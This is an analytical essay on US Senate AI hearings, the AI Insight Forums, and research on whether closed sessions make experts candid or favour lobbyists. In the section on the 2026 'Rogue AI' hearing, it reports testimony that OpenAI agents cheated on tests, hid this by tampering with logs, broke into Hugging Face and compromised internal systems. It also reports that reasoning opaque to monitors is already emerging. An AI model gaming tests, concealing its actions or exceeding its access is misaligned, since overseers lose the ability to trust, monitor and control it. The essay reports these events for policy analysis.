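Leach found that industry witnesses said, and senators repeated, that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies must lead because AI will carry the values of whoever builds it. In Leach's view, these ideas push present harms, such as scams and environmental damage, out of the discussion and make strict regulation seem futile or un-American.

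At the May 2023 hearing, Sam Altman of OpenAI testified with Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a frequent critic of the industry. Altman said he hoped AI would one day help cure cancer and tackle climate change, but that current systems "aren't yet capable of doing these things". He also said his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and asked that any new law not stop smaller companies, open-source developers and researchers from innovating. Montgomery wanted "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself.

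Leach's most useful observation is that senators dropped caveats when they repeated witnesses' claims. At the second hearing, Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without Altman's qualification. He may have meant future uses, but a listener could easily have missed that.

The evidence that senators got these ideas from industry is weaker. Leach compares William Dally of Nvidia's remark that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle" with Senator Cory Booker's use of the same image. But Booker used it before Dally did, at the first hearing in May 2023, and Dally spoke at the third, in September. The largest estimate of AI's benefits came from an academic, Stuart Russell, who put the cash value of human-level AI at $14 quadrillion or more and had also signed the call for a pause in training. Senators could have picked up all three ideas from the news.

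The study has other limits. Leach was the only coder and began the study looking for industry influence. The paper gives no count of how often each idea came up or was disputed. Without transcripts of the AI Insight Forums, nobody can test whether the same ideas dominated there. Still, a reader who doubts Leach's interpretation can check it against the hearing transcripts, as with the order of Booker's and Dally's remarks.

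### The hearing on rogue AI agents

In July 2026, AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test run by OpenAI. On 30 September, a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee held the hearing "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". The subcommittee's chair, Josh Hawley, had refused to attend the first AI Insight Forum because he wanted executives to testify publicly under oath.

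Five witnesses testified under oath, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), and none worked for a company that builds the most advanced models.

Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems and had investigated the incident, described what had happened. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents. Roughly 1,200 joined a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 took part in the break-in. Painter said the agents had found ways to cheat on their tests and then spent days trying to hide it, partly by interfering with logs. The attack on Hugging Face was "just an offshoot" of that larger effort.

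The other witnesses mostly brought proposals:

- Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, wanted independent evaluators involved throughout development. He also wanted companies to preserve the written reasoning that lets people see how a model reached its decisions.
- Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, recommended strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, when agents cause injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure.
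- Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, an industrial security company, asked for better sharing of threat information and a clear federal contact for utilities under attack.
- Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, wanted far more disclosure by AI companies and a large cut in the computing power they spend on automating their own research.

Senators could have learned things from this testimony that they did not already believe. Ohm warned that criminal statutes usually require proof of human intent, which is hard to find when an autonomous agent is involved. This matters for a bill Hawley had announced the day before, which would clarify that criminal penalties for hacking apply to AI companies and to users who deploy agents to commit crimes. Gaudette described an AI-assisted attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, that tried thousands of passwords and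 failed because the utility had changed its default credentials. He added that many small American utilities lack the staff and money to monitor their networks.

In the best exchange, Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked Hobbhahn how far AI systems were from communicating in a form people could no longer clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn replied. Researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason in language that was not entirely English. Gallego asked how anyone could monitor such a system, and Hobbhahn said researchers had no reliable solution yet.

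Other parts were closer to grandstanding. Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, said repeatedly that the Chinese Communist Party "wants to destroy our way of life", which would presumably score high on Park's scale. Gary Peters and Joni Ernst, from opposite parties, worried that a slowdown would give China the advantage. Leach had found senators absorbing this national-competition argument in 2023 and 2024, but here Gallego disputed it, asking why a government that tightly controls the internet would let rogue agents loose in its own economy.

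### The empty chair

Hawley said he had invited Altman, who declined. OpenAI told Roll Call that the invitation had arrived on the Friday five days before the hearing. The company said it was "deeply engaged with Congress" and had held "dozens of meetings in recent weeks" with members of both parties in both chambers.

Five days is short notice for a chief executive, but the subject can hardly have surprised OpenAI. Hawley had opened an investigation on about 10 September (Solender and Curi, 2026, *Scoop*) and had sent the company 16 written questions. The answers were due on 1 October (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*). Hawley held the hearing a day before that deadline, which weakens his own case a little, since he could have questioned Altman more sharply with the answers in hand.

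The "dozens of meetings" are harder to assess because OpenAI did not name the members or describe what its staff told them. Altman was due to see Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, within days of the break-in, according to *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence's top Democrat* (Stanciuc, 2026). Senators who attended such meetings may have learned more about the incident than the subcommittee did. But their colleagues could not compare what the company told each of them, and METR's staff had no chance to respond.

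Altman's absence mattered most when the subcommittee heard about the limits on METR's investigation of OpenAI. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) complained that there had been several rogue groups of agents, at least one of which had seriously compromised OpenAI's internal systems, and that METR had been allowed to investigate only one incident, with six days on the premises. Altman was the obvious person to explain those limits, and without him senators heard a serious accusation but no defence.

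The day before the hearing, President Trump and the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, met AI executives behind closed doors. The White House then announced that the executives had signed safety commitments, which Trump called "morally binding". Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, argued at the hearing that voluntary promises were not enough.

### What a hearing can get from a witness

Painter and Kokotajlo spoke under oath, so either could face a perjury charge for a deliberate lie about a material fact. An executive who briefs a senator in an office is not under oath. The oath probably matters most for facts that only a company knows, such as what its agents did and when its staff noticed. It matters much less for forecasts, such as Kokotajlo's estimate of about a 50 percent chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, because he could not be prosecuted for being wrong.

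A closed session can include rebuttal too, such as Matthew Biggs's call for strict oversight of spending at the ninth forum. But the hosts left that out of their summary, whereas the press reported Gallego's challenge on China the next day. A public record also lets people hold speakers to their words. Anyone can quote back to Altman the fear he voiced in 2023, and Kokotajlo and Painter (2026) have published their statements, in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, for other legislators to use. Experiments on audiences could test whether the prospect of being quoted also makes witnesses more guarded.

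Schumer's complaint about five-minute turns also applies to witnesses' opening statements. Kokotajlo had to fit a forecast, three reasons why misbehaving AI may become harder to detect, and two policy proposals into five minutes. But over a whole hearing, witnesses have far more time than the forums' guests had. The Judiciary hearings averaged about 43 minutes per witness, including senators' speeches and questions. The main weakness of hearings is that each senator starts over, often with questions that staff wrote beforehand, so few lines of questioning get as far as Gallego's did.

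The other weakness of public hearings is that executives may not attend. They have good reason to testify about the promise of their technology, but less reason to testify about a break-in by their own AI agents. A subpoena would compel them to attend, though it can damage relations with a company whose cooperation senators want. Hawley's subcommittee relied on an invitation. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general issued a subpoena instead.

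## Do experts speak more candidly when the doors are closed?

The hosts of the AI Insight Forums hoped that guests would speak more frankly in private. Senators could already read what companies and campaigners were willing to say in public, so the private sessions needed to add to that. Economists and political scientists have explained why an audience might make an expert less honest, and a few have measured what happens when closed meetings become public. Nearly all their evidence comes from members of decision-making bodies, such as central bankers and councillors, and very little from invited experts.

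### Three experts and an unpopular warning

An audience can distort advice by leading experts to pander, which means saying what the audience expects to hear instead of what their own information suggests. Even experts who are not cowardly or corrupt can pander simply because they care about being proved right.

Suppose a committee asks three experts whether a new technology is unsafe. Everyone, including the experts, initially thinks there is a 25 percent chance that it is. Each expert has also done private research that gives the correct answer 70 percent of the time, and the experts' errors are independent. Each must answer "safe" or "unsafe" without hearing the others, and each wants to look right when the truth comes out.

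Take an expert whose research points to danger. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

P(unsafe, given one warning) = (0.7 × 0.25) / (0.7 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.75) = 0.175 / 0.4 = 43.75%.

The research has greatly raised the expert's estimate of the danger, but the technology is still more likely to be safe than not, so the expert says "safe". An expert whose research found nothing wrong says the same. The committee hears "safe" three times whatever the research showed, so it still thinks the chance of danger is 25 percent.

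If all three reported their research honestly, the committee could combine the answers:

| Honest warnings out of three | How often this happens | Chance that the technology is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.4% | 2.6% |
| 1 | 37.8% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 25.2% | 43.75% |
| 3 | 10.6% | 80.9% |

Three honest warnings would raise the chance that a technology is unsafe to about 81 percent, and would occur about 10.6 percent of the time. A committee that changed its mind only in those cases would judge 81.6 percent of technologies correctly, compared with 75 percent if it always assumed safety. It would also catch 34 percent of the unsafe technologies, where before it caught none. Two warnings would put the chance at 43.75 percent, which should be enough for a committee to act if it thinks missing a danger is twice as bad as imposing a needless ban.

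Much of the problem comes from making experts choose between two words. An expert who could answer "about 44 percent" would reveal what the research found and would not look foolish if the technology turned out to be safe. Schumer asked for p(doom) figures at the eighth forum, and a chair could do the same at a public hearing. Meeting beforehand would also help, because if the experts found that all three had cause for concern, each would put the chance of danger at 81 percent and could comfortably say "unsafe" in public.

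Some of the other assumptions make the experts' warnings look more informative than they would be in practice. If all three experts had relied on the same safety test, for example, their three warnings would provide no more evidence than one. But the example also leaves out conscience, which would lead someone who fears an accident more than embarrassment to give the warning anyway.

The result also depends heavily on what the audience believes at the start. When research is right 70 percent of the time, experts who want to look right will follow it only if the audience initially puts the chance of danger between 30 and 70 percent. Below that range they withhold alarming evidence, and above it they withhold reassuring evidence. The senators who met in September 2026, two months after AI agents broke into Hugging Face, probably started with a higher estimate than their colleagues had in 2023,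 so witnesses may have found reassuring evidence harder to present than alarming evidence.

Closing the doors may not make experts more candid, because they can still look wrong to the senators in the room. Privacy removes the fear of looking wrong only if an expert worries mainly about people outside, such as reporters, colleagues or customers, and trusts those inside not to repeat the answer.

A financial stake changes the example more than privacy does. Suppose one of the three experts has invested in the technology and says "safe" whatever the research shows, while the other two honestly report a danger. If the committee knows about the investment, it can ignore the investor and put the chance of danger at about 64 percent. If it doesn't know, it will treat the investor's answer as honest and put the chance at 43.75 percent. Meeting in private would not make the investor more honest,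 because the investor is trying to get a particular decision, not hiding an opinion from the public. It could make matters worse, since nobody outside could later quote the false reassurance. The zero estimates at the eighth forum, which Stuart Russell attributed to guests with a financial interest, came in a closed session.

### Watching the decision and watching the result

In *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2005), the economist Andrea Prat showed that the effect of transparency depends on which facts the audience can see. In his model, an expert receives private information, makes a decision and wants to seem able. Nobody, including the expert, knows how able the expert is. The audience might see the decision itself, or only whether it turned out well.

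Prat gives a numerical example, recast here as a decision about whether to ban a technology. Dangerous and safe technologies are equally common, and the expert is equally likely to be able or not. An able expert always recognises a dangerous technology but can only guess about a safe one, while a less able expert guesses every time. Able experts therefore see signs of danger more often, so an expert who has seen them is 60 percent likely to be able, compared with 33 percent for one who has not.

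Now suppose the audience sees the decision, later finds out the truth, and believes that experts act on their private information. It would reason as follows:

- if the expert banned a dangerous technology, the chance that the expert is able rises to two-thirds;
- if the expert approved a dangerous technology, it falls to zero;
- if the technology was safe, it stays at one-half whatever the expert decided.

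Banning the technology therefore never makes an expert look less able than approving it, and sometimes makes them look much more able, so experts who have seen no danger will want to ban it too. Once the audience realises this, it can no longer judge an expert's ability from a ban. In the best outcome that remains, every expert makes the same decision regardless of the evidence and is right half the time.

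If the audience sees only whether the decision was right, it puts the chance that the expert is able at 60 percent after a success and 40 percent after a failure. The expert then does best by following the evidence. Keeping the decision secret therefore raises the success rate from 50 to 62.5 percent and lets the audience learn something about the expert's ability.

In this example experts pander by raising alarm, whereas in the example of the three experts they pandered by reassuring people. An audience can encourage warnings as well as silence them, because it pushes experts towards whatever people think a clever expert would notice. In a debate about AI, that could be a hidden danger or a neglected opportunity.

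Prat finds that secrecy is better only in some cases. If the able expert in his example could also recognise a safe technology at least three-quarters of the time, experts would act honestly even while the audience watched. The audience would then gain by watching, because it would learn more about which experts to trust.

Openness also does less harm when the results are easy to see. "Conformism is deterred only by the fear of failure," Prat writes. An expert who goes along with expectations against the evidence will often be wrong, but that risk deters the expert only if somebody will find out. Openness is therefore riskiest when the audience sees the decision long before it can judge the result. Prat's example is a health reform, whose provisions are public at once but whose effects take years to develop. Forecasts about catastrophe from AI have the same problem. Claims about what a company's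 software did last month can be checked much sooner, so Prat's argument gives little reason to hear them in private.

Prat's model fits the forums imperfectly because its remedy is to hide the expert's choice from the person who will judge the expert. The hosts hid their guests' remarks from the public but not from senators, whom many guests wanted to impress.

Some theorists expect publicity to produce more contrarians rather than more conformity. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, review models in which people who know how good their own information is take surprising positions to look confident. A legislator who hears a bold claim at a public hearing may not know whether the expert believes it or only wants to look confident.

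### Negotiators who want an audience

Many of the forums' guests represented a union, a company or a campaign, and their members or shareholders would judge whether they had stood firm. This made them closer to negotiators than to advisers. In *Open-door or closed-door?* (2004), the political scientist David Stasavage uses game theory to model such bargaining in both domestic and international talks.

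When constituents cannot tell whether their negotiator is on their side, letting them watch the talks gives the negotiator a reason to take a hard line to prove loyalty, even when a compromise would serve the constituents better. Behind closed doors, constituents cannot see a hard line, so compromise is easier. But a disloyal negotiator can also give away more without being caught.

An example with invented numbers, not taken from Stasavage's paper, shows why some negotiators still prefer to be watched. Two negotiators have ten units of benefit to divide, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. In private, they might settle on five each. If one side's constituents are watching, they will suspect a sell-out if their negotiator accepts less than seven, and the damage to the negotiator's standing would outweigh the benefit of the deal. The watched negotiator therefore has to refuse five.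 The other negotiator knows this and may accept three, which is better than nothing, leaving the watched negotiator with two more units than in private.

If both sets of constituents watch, each negotiator needs at least seven of the ten available units, so the talks fail, although both sides would have gained from an even split. Each negotiator may therefore want their own constituents to watch, even though both would be better off if neither group did.

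Stasavage finds support for his hypotheses in eighteenth-century disputes over opening national parliaments to the public and in the later dispute over opening meetings of the European Union's Council of Ministers. His argument is the best justification for Schumer's format, because Schumer said he wanted people with opposed interests to find common ground. It applies less well to the parts of the forums where guests only explained how AI works or what it might do.

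Private bargaining has its own distortions. Agranov and Tergiman's *Transparency Versus Back-Room Deals in Bargaining* reports a laboratory experiment in which subjects who had to compete with one another used private channels to seek favours from those in power. When the experimenters made all communication public, the subjects competed less and the outcomes were more equal. The subjects may well have been franker in private, but they used the privacy to seek a larger share.

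### The Federal Reserve's forgotten transcripts

The best evidence on how an audience changes discussion comes from an unplanned change at the US central bank. Staff had recorded meetings of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates, since the 1970s to help them write the minutes. Members believed the staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, while Congressman Henry Gonzalez was pressing the bank to be more open, members discovered that staff had kept typed transcripts. The bank soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and later extended the policy to new ones.

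Researchers can therefore read what the committee said when it thought nobody outside would ever know, and compare it with what many of the same people said afterwards. The change also surprised most members, so they had not brought it about to suit their style of discussion.

Alan Greenspan, the committee's chairman, had told Congress that publication would stop members from raising "half-thought-through, but nonetheless potentially valuable, notions". James Madison had made much the same argument about the secret convention that wrote the US Constitution in 1787.

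Ellen Meade and David Stasavage tested Greenspan's prediction in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008). At each meeting Greenspan proposed an interest rate and the other members then gave their opinions. Meade and Stasavage used the transcripts from 1989 to 1997 to record whether each member voiced disagreement with the proposal. Members were less likely to voice disagreement after 1993, even allowing for the state of the economy and the bank's inflation forecasts.

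Two further results support Meade and Stasavage's interpretation. The committee had always published its votes, so releasing transcripts should not have changed how members voted, and they found that it didn't. They also found that members became less likely to object aloud and then vote with Greenspan anyway. Before 1993, some members had apparently used the discussion to raise doubts they were not prepared to vote on, which is the sort of candour that supporters of closed sessions hope for.

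A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, however. In the same years, President Clinton was appointing governors with more academic backgrounds, and the economy was changing. Hansen and colleagues therefore looked for a pattern that only concern for reputation would explain. They reasoned that publication should affect newcomers most, because a newcomer has more to prove than a member whose record is already well known.

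The researchers studied 19 members who were serving when the news broke, from four years before it to four years after. They counted words, statements, questions and numbers, and used a machine-learning method that sorts words into topics to track what each member talked about. They analyzed two parts of the meeting separately. In the first, members describe the economy, largely from material they have prepared. In the second, they respond to the chairman's proposal.

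After 1993, the average member spoke 30 percent more words in the second part but made 16 percent fewer statements and asked 29 percent fewer questions, which suggests longer speeches and less back-and-forth. Members also quoted 45 percent more numbers. Part of the fall in statements may be an artefact, because the bank began to edit its transcripts lightly after 1993 and may have cut some short interjections.

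The comparison by experience avoids this difficulty unless the editors treated newcomers differently. Hansen and colleagues estimated how much more a member's behaviour changed than that of a colleague with 20 more years at the bank, as a percentage of the average before 1993:

| Change in a less experienced member, relative to a veteran | Describing the economy | Debating the chairman's proposal |
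|---|---|---|
| Numbers quoted | +48% | +78% |
| Statements made | No clear change | −34% |
| Questions asked | No clear change | −52% |
| Estimated probability of not dissenting | Not measured | +3.5% |

Newcomers seem to have prepared harder. They brought more data to the meetings and raised a wider range of topics when describing the economy. Economists call this the discipline effect. But when newcomers responded to Greenspan, they covered a narrower range of topics, asked fewer questions and were slightly less likely to disagree. This conformity effect appeared in the less scripted part of the meeting, where frankness would have been most useful.

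Hansen and colleagues then tried to compare the strength of the two effects. They measured how well each member's choice of topics predicted what colleagues, and Greenspan in particular, talked about later. By this measure, the newcomers became more influential after 1993. Their influence on Greenspan from one meeting to the next rose by 2 to 12 percent relative to veterans, depending on how they measured similarity. The researchers conclude that discipline was probably at least as strong as conformity.

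That conclusion is less secure than the finding that meetings became more scripted. People can talk about the same topics as a newcomer without learning anything from the newcomer, and Hansen and colleagues do not claim that interest-rate decisions improved. They also ran their test on a made-up change in October 1990. The estimated rise in newcomers' use of numbers when describing the economy was about as large as the rise estimated after the real change, though too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The evidence on dissent is also fragile. When Hansen and colleagues applied their method to Meade and Stasavage's record of spoken dissent, the result was in the same direction but not statistically significant.

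The fall in questions is the finding most directly relevant to the forums, because it supports Senator Rounds's argument that lawmakers ask more freely in private. The least experienced members at the Federal Reserve asked fewer questions once they expected the public to read them, even though the public would have to wait five years to do so.

### Closed sessions in parliaments and town halls

The evidence from legislatures is less consistent. Many philosophers of democracy would expect debate to be better in public, where they think people have to defend their positions with reasons others could accept, not just state what they want. *Public openness of deliberation* (2012) traces this idea to Jürgen Habermas, who has defended it throughout his career, and to Claudia Landwehr, who thinks that even doors left "ajar" would have this effect.

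Jürg Steiner and three colleagues developed the Discourse Quality Index to test such claims. Coders read the record of a parliamentary debate and score each speech on several scales, including how fully the speaker justifies a demand, whether they appeal to the common good, and how much respect they show for other people's arguments. In *Deliberative Politics in Action* (2004), Steiner and his colleagues found a more respectful tone and more understanding of other positions in closed sessions than in public ones.

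Respect is valuable in a legislature, particularly if it makes people willing to change their minds, but respectful speakers are not necessarily candid. The index has no scale for truthfulness because a coder cannot tell from a transcript what a speaker privately believes. A courteous closed session could contain as much pandering as a bad-tempered public one. Some of the courtesy may also come from differences between committees and full chambers rather than from the closed door, since committees do different work and their members know the subject and see one another often.

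Norway and Denmark apply opposite rules to similar local bodies. Norwegian law opens all meetings of municipal committees and executive boards to the press and public. Danish law closes them and forbids members to disclose what their colleagues said, though they may report their own remarks. In interviews with 40 people in two municipalities in each country, most of them local politicians, the Danes described committees as the place where they really worked things out. One mayor said he could float an idea and withdraw it if someone had a better argument. A Danish politician called the presence of a journalist "the biggest game-changer".

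The Norwegians had moved their frank conversations into private party meetings, where each group settled its position before the public meeting and then held to it. When asked which meetings were best for constructive debate, 11 of 15 Norwegians chose the preparatory party meeting and only one chose committees, while 12 of 20 Danes chose committees and five chose the executive board. Opposition members suffered most, because the governing parties had usually made up their minds before the opposition could speak.

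The Norwegian rule therefore seems to have replaced a private conversation between parties with private conversations within them. This evidence comes from politicians' own accounts, and they have reason to speak well of meetings that nobody can watch. A comparison of four municipalities is also too small to show whether the law or a different party culture explains the gap. The Danish system was partly open, since councils published agendas and minutes that showed how each member voted. Local journalists could call both sides afterwards and ask for their reasons, and the Danish journalists interviewed did not particularly object to the system.

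*Negotiating with your mouth full* sets out the argument that opening formal meetings of the Council of the European Union gives negotiators an incentive to move their discussions to more informal settings, especially on sensitive issues. At the Federal Reserve, Greenspan visited other governors privately in the week before a meeting. Hansen and colleagues tested whether such visits explained their findings by analysing only the presidents of the regional banks, who were less likely to have them. The main results became stronger.

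*Parliamentary Transparency* (Neuman, 2024), an evidence review for the Open Government Partnership, describes mixed findings on whether open meetings hinder negotiation. Sarah Anderson surveyed American legislators and found that open meetings make it harder to negotiate, especially for those who fear their own party's primary voters. Jeffrey Harden and Justin Kirkland compared American states before and after they applied open-meeting rules to their legislatures. They found negligible effects on the number of bills passed, party-line voting and budget delays, where effects should have appeared if openness prevented compromise.

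These findings can both be true if legislators dislike open meetings but find ways around them, as the Norwegians did. The studies also measured different things. Anderson asked legislators about their experience, and people tend to blame the rules when a deal fails. Harden and Kirkland measured outcomes, which cannot show whether anybody spoke less frankly.

Switzerland provides some of the clearest evidence that reputation is the cause. When the upper house of its parliament switched from a show of hands to electronic voting and published each member's votes, members became less likely to depart from their party's position. The study, which Neuman summarises, used the lower house's votes on the same bills as a control. Only members seeking re-election changed their behaviour, while those about to retire voted as before. This evidence concerns votes rather than speech, but as at the Federal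 Reserve, people with more of their career at stake reacted more.

In *The Adverse Effects of Sunshine* (2012), Edmund Malesky, Paul Schuler and Anh Tran report a randomised field experiment in Vietnam's National Assembly. They had an online newspaper publish information about what randomly chosen delegates did in query sessions, where the assembly questions ministers. On average the publicity made no difference. But in the provinces with the most internet access, where the publicity was most intense, these delegates took less part in the sessions and did worse at the next election.

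This study has the strongest design of those discussed here because it used random selection, but its findings are the hardest to apply elsewhere because Vietnam is a one-party state. A delegate there who embarrasses a minister has more to fear from the party than from voters, while an American senator usually gains by being seen to ask an awkward question. The experiment is still a useful reminder that speakers respond to particular people in the audience, so a camera matters because of who is watching.

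### From central bankers to invited experts

The people in these studies were members of the body that made the decision, whereas the guests at the forums were outsiders who came once, gave their opinions and left. This difference may be smaller than it looks, since Hansen and colleagues describe Greenspan's committee as working rather like an advisory body, in which other members could argue with him but could rarely, if ever, pass a policy he opposed. A junior member deciding whether to contradict Greenspan was in roughly the same position as an expert deciding whether to contradict a powerful senator.

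But committee members also shared an obligation to get interest rates right, and they had no commercial interest in a particular answer. The chief executives at the first forum ran companies that the proposed laws would regulate. Privacy can relieve the embarrassment that Greenspan's colleagues felt about publishing half-formed ideas, but an executive who knows exactly what the company wants has less of that embarrassment. Daniel Naurin's study comparing how lobbyists argue in public and in private is closer to the executives' situation than anything from the Federal Reserve.

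Executives might tell senators in private about an unreleased product, a security flaw or a disagreement among their own staff, which they could not discuss in front of competitors and investors. But competitors were in the room at the first forum, so it was a poor place to reveal a commercial secret. A meeting between one company and a few senators would allow more of that kind of candour, though nobody would be there to contradict the company.

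The research probably applies best to the independent academics among the guests. Their work depends on a reputation for being right, many were young enough to have careers ahead of them, and they might well hesitate to voice a doubtful worry on television. But few of the forums' guests were academics. Privacy also would not have helped an academic who was worried about offending a technology company that funds their laboratory, because the company might have had a representative in the room.

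Theory also makes conflicting predictions about staff. Park and Kim (2025), in *International bureaucrats under transparency*, point out that officials who support international negotiations might respond to publicity by taking up contentious issues that matter to the public, or by avoiding them whenever possible. The same uncertainty applies to anyone who advises but does not decide, since voters cannot punish them and they may care most about how their next employer sees them.

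The forums also lacked two conditions that seem to have made private discussion work elsewhere, one of which is familiarity among the participants. Nearly all the forums' guests attended only once. The Federal Reserve's committee meets eight times a year, and Danish councillors serve together for a whole term, so members learn whom they can trust with a half-formed idea.

Candour also depends on confidentiality. Danish councillors may not repeat what a colleague said in committee, and before 1993 the Federal Reserve's members believed that no verbatim record would survive. Guests at the forums had no such assurance, so anyone with an unpopular opinion had to expect a reporter to hear of it by evening, perhaps in a rival's words. That could discourage candour more than a public hearing, where speakers can at least point to a transcript if they are misquoted.

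Some witnesses have also been very frank in public, as Marius Hobbhahn and Daniel Kokotajlo were at Hawley's 2026 hearing. But both led organisations that exist to study or warn about the risks of AI, so speaking out may have improved their standing. Experts who hold back in public are harder to spot, because they say something bland or decline the invitation.

Researchers can measure how privacy affected the Federal Reserve's meetings only because staff kept a full record of them without most members knowing. Without such a record of the forums, outsiders cannot compare what guests said there with their written statements.

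## Do closed sessions give lobbyists more influence?

Privacy affects who hears a claim and who can answer it, even if it does not make experts more candid. Critics of the AI Insight Forums feared that companies would steer senators unchallenged behind closed doors. Some scholars of Congress argue that lobbyists gain more from open proceedings, because they watch legislators far more closely than the public does and can punish those who displease them. Both arguments are plausible, and which one holds depends largely on whether the lobbyists are inside the closed room.

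### Claims that no rival hears

Many of the experts whom legislators consult about a technology work for the companies that sell it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal paper, argues that AI is especially prone to regulatory capture because the technology changes quickly, companies know more about it than regulators do, and a few companies hold most of the resources.

Suppose a company tells a senator that a licensing rule would cost every start-up $2 million. At a public hearing, a rival, an academic or a reporter might point out that the figure is based on the strictest version of the rule. In a private meeting, there may be nobody who knows enough to object, so the company can mislead the senator without lying, by leaving out the cheaper versions.

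A well-informed opponent can correct a misleading claim if they are in the room, or if a record lets them respond later. The forums usually included opponents, such as the labour leader who answered Clearview AI's chief executive at the fourth session. One-to-one meetings have neither an opponent present nor a record that allows a later response. Most of the "dozens of meetings" that OpenAI reported holding with members of Congress in September 2026 were probably one-to-one.

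Companies can also comment on bills before the public sees them. In September 2026, AI companies and advocacy groups were both giving Senate and House staff feedback on the unreleased draft of a bipartisan AI bill, according to Semafor's Washington newsletter. People without contacts on Capitol Hill could not see the draft to comment on it.

The best-known study of how AI companies influence American policy is *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), by Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande. They asked 17 AI policy experts what regulatory capture would look like and how companies might bring it about. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, to weak regulation, or to rules that favoured some goals too heavily over others. They mentioned these channels most often:

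| Channel | What it involves | Experts who mentioned it (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Shaping which problems and solutions policymakers consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying and other direct attempts to persuade officials | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing researchers, for example through funding | 10 |
| Information management | Controlling what policymakers learn, for example by withholding facts | 9 |
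| Cultural capture through status | Benefiting from the deference that officials show to prestigious people | 7 |
| Media capture | Shaping news coverage | 7 |

Closed sessions could help companies with several of these forms of influence. Guests at a forum can steer the agenda, and lawmakers may defer to a room full of famous executives. Information management is easiest in private, because outsiders can't spot what a company has left out. But academic and media capture work much the same in open and closed sessions. Agenda-setting also works well in public, as when senators at the Judiciary Committee's hearings repeated the industry's claims without the caveats.

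The study records what 17 people thought at an early stage of the debate. An expert's mention of a channel of influence doesn't show that it changed a law, and people who study AI policy may notice when industry influences a law more readily than when it fails to. Besides more open meetings, Wei and colleagues recommended more technical expertise in government, independent funding for research, and better access for civil society.

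### How lobbyists argue in private

If private access corrupts lobbyists' arguments, they should argue differently when they think nobody else is listening. The political scientist Daniel Naurin tested this on business lobbyists in *Deliberation Behind Closed Doors* (2007), looking for the civilising effect that theorists such as Jürgen Habermas expect publicity to have on argument.

Naurin compared private letters from companies and trade associations to the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, with arguments that businesses made in public. He also interviewed professional lobbyists in Brussels and Stockholm. He did not find the civilising effect, as the lobbyists appealed to the public interest at least as much in private as in public.

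An official cannot easily defend a policy to colleagues by saying it will raise one company's profits, so even in private a competent lobbyist supplies a better reason. In public, a trade association also has to impress its own members, as negotiators do in David Stasavage's model when they are watched.

Naurin's result weakens the claim that closed doors make lobbyists more selfish, but it doesn't show that closed doors make them more truthful. A letter about protecting jobs can contain a false estimate of how many jobs are at risk, and a trade union will find it harder to rebut if the letter is private. Lobbyists may also be more careful in letters than in conversation. Commission officials do not run for election, so Naurin's lobbyists had no campaign money to offer them, whereas the case against open proceedings rests largely on American senators' need for campaign money.

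### Lobbyists in the public gallery

James D'Angelo and Brent Ranalli argued for secrecy in *The Dark Side of Sunlight* (2019), an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, saying that the sunshine reforms of the 1970s had given lobbyists a way to supervise Congress. D'Angelo founded the Congressional Research Institute, a private group unrelated to the Congressional Research Service. The institute presents its evidence in *Why A Well-Functioning Legislature Requires a Balance of Sunshine and Secrecy*, published by the Scholars Strategy Network. The institute argues that "public access" in practice means "lobbyist access", since few members of the public have time to follow a markup.

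The institute adds that there is no evidence the public knows more about Congress than it did before the reforms. It also points to two widely admired laws, the tax reform of 1986 and the Clean Air Act amendments of 1990, that lawmakers negotiated in private despite protests. These examples prove little by themselves because the institute does not compare them with bad bargains also struck in private.

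The philosopher Brian Kogelmann explains more fully why lobbyists need to watch legislators. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023), an anonymous essay, summarises his book *Secret Government* (2021). Kogelmann starts with American elections, where buying votes was common before the secret ballot prevented buyers from checking whether voters had kept the bargain. He proposes that legislators also vote by secret ballot, in committee and on the floor. The public would learn the totals but not how each member voted, and members would hold much of the debate, especially at markups, behind closed doors.

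No court will enforce a deal between a donor and a legislator, so they have to trust each other, which they can do because they deal with each other repeatedly. A donor who sees a legislator deliver will give again, so a legislator who wants more donations has a reason to deliver. If the donor cannot see what the legislator did, the legislator can take the money and do nothing, so the donor has little reason to pay.

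An example with invented numbers shows how much a secret ballot could hide. A donor has paid one member of a 21-member committee to support an amendment, and thinks it equally likely that the member will keep the bargain or break it. The donor also expects each of the other 20 members to vote for the amendment with a probability of one half. The amendment fails by 11 votes to 10. If the member kept the bargain, exactly nine of the other 20 voted for it, which has a probability of 16.0 percent. If the member broke it, ten of them did, which has a probability of 17.6 percent. The chance that the member cheated is therefore

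17.6 / (17.6 + 16.0) = 52.4 percent.

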